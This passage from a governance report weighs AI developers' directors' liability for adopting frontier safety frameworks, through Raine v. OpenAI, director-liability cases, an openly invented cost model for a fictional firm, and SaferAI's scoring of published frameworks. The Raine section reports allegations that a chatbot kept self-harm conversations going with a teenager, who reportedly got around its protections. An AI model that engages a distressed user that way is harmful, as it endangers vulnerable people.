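The Minnesota court's worry applies to AI to some extent. A developer that promises Level 3 and achieves Level 2 may look worse to a jury than one that promised nothing and achieved Level 1. But having no written rules is a poor defense. Plaintiffs can cite competitors' published frameworks as evidence of what careful developers do, and a company with no policy on biological weapons would have to explain why it had none. The risk of liability probably discourages unusually strict rules more than it discourages having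 rules at all.

Evidence law also treats tightening a safeguard differently from loosening one. Courts usually bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them, though California does not extend this protection to claims that a product was defective. No comparable rule protects a company that relaxed a safeguard before someone was hurt.

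### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in San Francisco. Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

When the parents amended their complaint in October 2025, they focused it on the claim that OpenAI had loosened its safeguards. They allege that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before launching the model that Adam used, OpenAI allegedly instructed it to keep such conversations going and give users space to feel heard. In February 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told the model only to take care in risky situations. The parents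 allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep people using the product, that it cut safety testing to about a week to launch ahead of Google, and that Altman personally overruled employees who wanted more time.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the complaint, the company said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its protections and broken its terms of use, and that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it. There is also an innocent explanation for the alleged changes. A flat refusal can leave a distressed person feeling rejected, and a supportive reply might do more good.

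The documents in dispute govern how a model talks to users, so they are not a safety framework as this report uses the term. But a plaintiff could attack a loosened framework in the same way, by comparing the old and new versions and asking the jury why the company changed it. Developers publish dated versions, so this takes little investigation. The argument does not require a board vote either. Altman is a director of OpenAI, but the claims against him concern what he allegedly did as chief executive.

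### When an injured person can reach a director

A board vote can matter more in an injury suit than it did in the Wells Fargo cases. Directors can be liable for their own negligence, though not for the company's just because they sit on its board. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a condominium resident had put up outdoor lights after a burglary. The directors of the owners' association ordered her to remove them, and an intruder later attacked her in the dark. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally. It held that directors can be liable to injured outsiders for authorizing or taking part in harmful conduct, or for unreasonably failing to act on a known hazard under their control.

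If Wexcombe's board has reserved to itself the power to grant waivers, every director who votes for one has personally authorized the release. An outside director who leaves waivers to the chief executive has not authorized it, but could still be accused of failing to act on a warning. In both cases, the exculpation clause covers only damages owed to the company or its stockholders, so it does not protect the director from claims by anyone else.

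The vote can also increase the damages the company owes. In California, a jury can award punitive damages against a company for an employee's malicious conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or approved it, or knowingly kept on a dangerous employee. Malicious conduct includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of others' safety. Minutes showing that the full board waived a safeguard would establish who authorized the release, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the decision was despicable. The company's best defense would be good reasons for the decision, recorded at the time.

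This risk to directors is easy to exaggerate. A person harmed with a stolen model would first have to persuade a court that Wexcombe owed a duty to strangers and that the thieves' crimes did not break the chain of causation. Even then, the plaintiff would normally sue the company, which has more money. A Delaware company can also reimburse a director who acted in good faith for damages owed to an outsider, which it cannot do for damages in a derivative suit. The exception is again a catastrophe that bankrupts the company, because injured people would then have more reason to sue directors personally.

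## Which incentive weighs more for a director deciding whether to own a policy?

Wexcombe's directors still have to vote on the resolution. Adopting it would lower their liability if they respond to what they learn and raise it if they do not. Each director has to guess which is more likely and weigh that against the risk of leaving the policy to the executives.

### Four courses

The board could choose any of these arrangements:

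- **No board policy.** The executives keep the framework, and the directors get no regular reports. This is how Wexcombe works now.
- **Reports only.** The executives keep the framework, but the head of safety reports to the board, as in the middle course described earlier.
- **Firm adoption.** The board adopts strict commitments that only it can change. It sets up no regular reports and no procedure for exceptions.
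- **Adoption with a procedure.** The board adopts the framework, gets the same reports, and writes down how it will amend or waive a rule: whose advice it must hear, who votes if some directors have a conflict, and when a waiver expires.

Wexcombe's resolution is close to adoption with a procedure, although it names only who can make changes and not how.

OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a written procedure for one kind of exception but leaves the decision to executives. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

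### Putting numbers on the choice

A director's expected cost from ignored warnings is the product of five numbers:

> chance of a serious breach × chance that the directors learn of it × chance that they then fail to act × chance that a claim survives dismissal × personal cost

A serious breach here means that Wexcombe sells a model without the safeguard its framework originally required, even under an approved exception, and suffers a major loss as a result. The directors fail to act if they neither stop the sale nor make a proper decision to allow it. The personal harm to a director is mostly lost time and a damaged reputation, plus a small allowance for the rare case in which directors pay damages themselves.

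All the numbers below are invented, because nobody has good data on most of them. They cover one director over a few years on the board. The personal cost is $1 million whichever course the director takes, and for now no statute requires Wexcombe to follow its framework.

| Course | Serious breach | Directors learn of it | Claim survives if they ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No board policy | 10% | 20% | 20% |
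| Reports only | 8% | 90% | 20% |
| Firm adoption | 6% | 50% | 40% |
| Adoption with a procedure | 6% | 90% | 40% |

Reports prevent a few breaches because executives know the board will hear about them. Adoption prevents a few more by removing the chief executive's power to grant waivers. Adoption with a procedure might prevent more breaches than firm adoption because it includes reports, or fewer because the board can approve exceptions, so both get the same figure. If directors ignore a warning, adoption also doubles a claim's chance of surviving because a stockholder can argue that they disregarded a duty they knew they had, though most such claims still fail.

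Suppose the board fails to act on half of the warnings it receives. With no board policy, each director's expected cost is 10% × 20% × 50% × 20% × $1 million, or $2,000. It is $6,000 under firm adoption and $7,200 with reports only. Under adoption with a procedure, the most thorough system, it is $10,800, more than five times the cost with no system.

A more diligent board would reduce all four figures in the same proportion, so their order would not change. Under this formula, directors always do best by staying ignorant. The formula resembles Arlen's model, in which companies are punished more because they monitor their employees.

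The formula omits the other kind of oversight claim, that the directors never tried to find out. Shapira argues that this claim mainly serves to combat willful blindness, because directors otherwise have strong incentives to remain ignorant. The claim's expected cost to a director is the chance of a serious breach, times the chance that the directors do not learn of it, times the chance that the claim survives, times the personal cost.

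Without a statute, such claims rarely succeed, so suppose 5% survive against a board with no regular reports and none against a board that has them. This adds $4,000 if there is no board policy (10% × 80% × 5% × $1 million) and $1,500 under firm adoption.

The next table gives the totals for a board that ignores half of its warnings and a board that ignores one in twenty. The last two columns repeat the calculation assuming that a law such as SB 53 requires Wexcombe to follow its framework. In that case, a claim over an ignored warning has a 60% chance of surviving whoever owns the framework, and a claim over missing reports has a 20% chance.

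| Course | No statute, ignores half | No statute, ignores 1 in 20 | Statute, ignores half | Statute, ignores 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No board policy | $6,000 | $4,200 | $22,000 | $16,600 |
| Reports only | $7,200 | $720 | $21,600 | $2,160 |
| Firm adoption | $7,500 | $2,100 | $15,000 | $6,900 |
| Adoption with a procedure | $10,800 | $1,080 | $16,200 | $1,620 |

### What reverses the ranking

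Without a statute, which option is cheapest for directors depends on how often they act on warnings. Having no board policy is the cheapest option if they ignore half of their warnings and the most expensive if they ignore one in twenty. A reports-only approach becomes cheaper than no board policy when directors ignore fewer than about 38% of warnings, and adopting a policy with a procedure becomes cheaper than no board policy below about 23%.

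The other inputs matter less. Doubling the personal cost doubles every figure but doesn't change their order. Preventing breaches helps, but for the board that ignores half of its warnings, adoption with a procedure would have to cut the chance of a serious breach to about 3.3% to match having no board policy. That is a third of the chance with no board policy.

Under a statute, having no board policy becomes the most expensive course for both attentive and inattentive boards, because ignorance of a central legal obligation is much harder to defend. Adopting a policy with a procedure also becomes cheaper than receiving reports only. The second result depends entirely on the assumption that adoption prevents some breaches, because the vote no longer affects whether a claim survives. Without that assumption, the two courses are equally expensive.

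For directors who expect to act on warnings, the protection of being informed outweighs the danger of the record. This is a strong reason to demand reports but a weak reason to also adopt the framework. Compared with reports alone, adoption with a procedure raises a diligent director's expected cost by $360 without a statute and lowers it by $540 with one. Neither difference means much, because every input is a guess.

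The procedure might decide the matter by changing how directors behave. A waiver that expires on a fixed date forces another vote, and requiring a meeting within two days of any result above the threshold makes that result hard to overlook. Without a statute, adopting a policy with a procedure exposes directors to less liability than receiving reports alone if it leads them to ignore less than two-thirds as many warnings. A reduction that large seems plausible, but no one has measured it.

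Directors may also misjudge how they would respond to a warning. Most people joining a board would probably say they would act on one about biological weapons, while imagining that it would arrive in an ordinary week, when no competitor had just launched a better product. The board's response to its last unwelcome report is better evidence of how it will act than its members' intentions. A director who expects colleagues to ignore half of such warnings should consider leaving the board.

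The calculation counts only costs to directors. It omits the harm a stolen model might do to other people, and the lawsuits that they or misled investors might bring. For a diligent board without a statute, the reports-only option is the cheapest. It saves a director $360 compared with adoption, but the chance of a serious breach is 8% instead of 6%.

### The attraction of a vague policy

Directors can also reduce their exposure by adopting a policy that is hard to break. Instead of requiring Security Level 3, Wexcombe's board could promise "security appropriate to each model's capabilities". If the head of safety then reported that the company had reached only Level 2, the directors could say they had thought Level 2 appropriate.

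Suppose the vaguer wording cuts the chance that a claim over an ignored warning survives from 40% to 20%. Without a statute, the expected cost of adoption with a procedure then falls from $10,800 to $5,400 for directors who ignore half of their warnings, which makes it their cheapest option. They would have a formal vote, quarterly reports and an amendment procedure, but hardly any result could put the company clearly in breach. Directors who ignore one warning in twenty would save only $540, so vague wording most benefits the boards that ignore the most warnings.

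A policy that the board can easily amend appeals to directors for the same reason. If they can relax a rule quickly, they can avoid being caught breaking it, and a court will usually defer to the amendment.

This benefit depends on the wording not affecting safety. If employees who are unsure where the limit is start releasing more dangerous models, the chance of a serious breach will rise. Once that chance passes about 6.7%, the inattentive board does worse than it would with no board policy.

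Vague wording also has disadvantages for directors that the calculation leaves out. After a disaster, they could not say that they had decided in advance which test results needed their attention. Executives will also struggle to decide what to report, and if they report very little, the board will be close to having no reporting system.

### Reasons to be precise

Some of the pressure to be precise comes from the law. A company that signs the European Union's code of practice has to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria, and general assurances may not meet those criteria. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which makes the frameworks worth reading but also penalizes developers for promising more than they have to.

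Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document separate from their main safety policy. Anthropic says it will use other documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to legal requirements.

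Separating the compliance document from the main policy may affect directors. If the company publishes only the compliance document to satisfy SB 53, breaking a stricter promise in the main policy might not violate the statute. A stockholder could then have to rely on a private rule, as with the smaller Wexcombe. The separation lets the company make ambitious promises without turning each one into a legal duty, but it also lets the company put its vaguest language in the document it can be fined for violating.

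The other reason is credibility. Customers, employees and governments can rely on a commitment only if they can tell when the company breaks it. A developer that wants competitors to match its safeguards also needs to tell them what those safeguards are.

A board can define the dangers that concern it, the results that must reach it, and the people who can grant an exception, while leaving the choice of tests to executives. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, which is a practical reason unrelated to liability.

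### How specific the published frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, examined what twelve developers had committed to. They adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. They scored every framework on each criterion, from 0% if the developer did not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

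Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50% on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Outsiders can therefore often learn roughly how a company will decide, but not how much danger would lead it to refuse.

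Two developers revised their frameworks during the study, and in both cases some commitments became weaker:

- **xAI.** In February 2025 it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain situations. By August it said only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and the commitment to outside testing was gone.
- **Google DeepMind.** One threshold had covered models that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling its pace compared with 2020 to 2024. The September 2025 version refers to acceleration "from historical rates" and gives no number. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

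Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, which they contrast with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which the company explained at length. They acknowledge that companies have an incentive to be vague, because detailed commitments may expose them to liability. But they write that this exposure is part of the accountability a framework is supposed to provide.

The scores measure documents, so a careless company that promises a lot can outscore a careful one that publishes little. SaferAI had also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. But studying documents is a good way to assess vagueness, because a court or an investor would start with the same text.

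### Who approves the frameworks

If fear of liability shapes what boards do, we might see its effect in which boards approve their companies' frameworks. The entries below for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies' own policies, and the rest come mainly from passages that Stelling and colleagues quote or describe. The last column shows the score they gave each developer for oversight by a board risk committee.

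| Developer and version | Who makes the decisions | Board's documented role | Board oversight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes | Approves policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | 25% (for the May 2025 version) |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides on policy changes and releases | A committee oversees decisions; the board can reverse them | 90% |
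| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review policy changes | Little or none | 10% or less |
| Meta, 2025 | A leadership team | Little or none | 10% or less |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Senior executives with delegated authority over risk | Little or none | 10% or less |
| Amazon, 2025 | Senior leadership, who receive any result above a critical threshold | Little or none | 10% or less |
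| xAI, August 2025 | A loosely described process | Little or none | 10% or less |

The evaluation does not identify anyone who must approve an amendment at the last four developers, so the table shows who handles risks or releases there instead. Several entries may soon be out of date. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta tested its Muse Spark model under an updated version of Meta's own framework. Google DeepMind added a governance section in April 2026, but a review of the new version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin".

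The scores do not measure adoption. OpenAI received 90% because it has a board committee for safety and security, yet its chief executive can change the framework unless the board steps in. Similarly, OpenAI says that its legal staff manage updates to its newer compliance document, and that material updates go to the same committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". Anthropic received 25% because it had no such committee, even though its board has to approve every change to the policy. In the terms used for Wexcombe, OpenAI's arrangement is close to "reports only", with a board power to reverse decisions, and Anthropic's is close to "adoption with a procedure".

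Only three of the twelve developers scored above 10% on this criterion. The third, the South Korean internet company Naver, also received 90%. Its board, or the board's risk committee, makes the final decisions.

Anthropic's board approves the text of the policy. It also gets a quarterly update on reports of possible noncompliance, and prompt notice of any confirmed case that involves a material safety risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. But if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the assessment.

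Directors who wanted to avoid liability would hardly volunteer for those decisions. A plaintiff could describe each one as a choice to accept a serious danger because other companies were doing the same. But courts protect directors who make considered decisions, so a cautious lawyer might still have recommended the arrangement.

The content of Anthropic's policy fits the theory of vagueness better. The board owns the policy, but the safety goals in the company's published roadmap are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which safeguards future models will need. Directors worried about lawsuits might want this combination, but so might directors who thought the technology was changing too quickly for fixed rules, which is the reason Anthropic gives.

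### The bank regulator's change of wording

In banking, commenters publicly raised worries about directors' liability before a regulator softened a rule. In January 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, proposed standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Each board was to "ensure" that its bank established and implemented an effective framework for managing risk, and the board or its risk committee was to approve any change. According to OCC (2014), many commenters strongly opposed the word "ensure". Some argued that it sounded like a guarantee of results, could make directors liable for managers' actions even after reasonable oversight, and would make directors harder to recruit. The final version, published that September, dropped the words "duty" and "ensure". Boards now had to "require management" to establish and implement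 the framework, and to approve only significant changes. The OCC also added an expectation that boards monitor compliance, and kept one that they challenge management when necessary. It said it had never meant to give directors managerial work or make them guarantee results. Commenters had also complained about the burden on boards, and nobody can tell which argument persuaded the OCC.

### Why this does not reveal directors' motives

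The AI companies' arrangements are even harder to interpret, because there is no public record of objections. A policy shows who approves changes, but not why the company chose that person.

The same pattern also fits opposite theories about how liability affects directors. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose boards are the most involved, do little besides AI. Their directors may have accepted a larger role because they were not worried about lawsuits, or because they were worried that a court would call safety mission critical and ask what they had done about it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have many other businesses, and their boards may regard an AI safety framework as one technical policy among hundreds. This difference in business focus could explain the pattern even if no director thought about personal liability.

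Vague wording has other likely causes too. Researchers disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, companies want to keep some safeguards secret, and executives want freedom to respond to competitors. Lawyers reviewing a draft may be thinking about fines and fraud suits against the company, which are separate from the directors' own liability.

Better evidence would come from early drafts, legal advice and board minutes, but companies rarely release these unless someone sues. Another approach would be to compare boards under different laws. If fear of personal liability is important, boards in Texas and Nevada, where directors face less liability, should be more willing to adopt firm commitments than boards in Delaware. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because there are too few leading developers and they differ in too many other ways.
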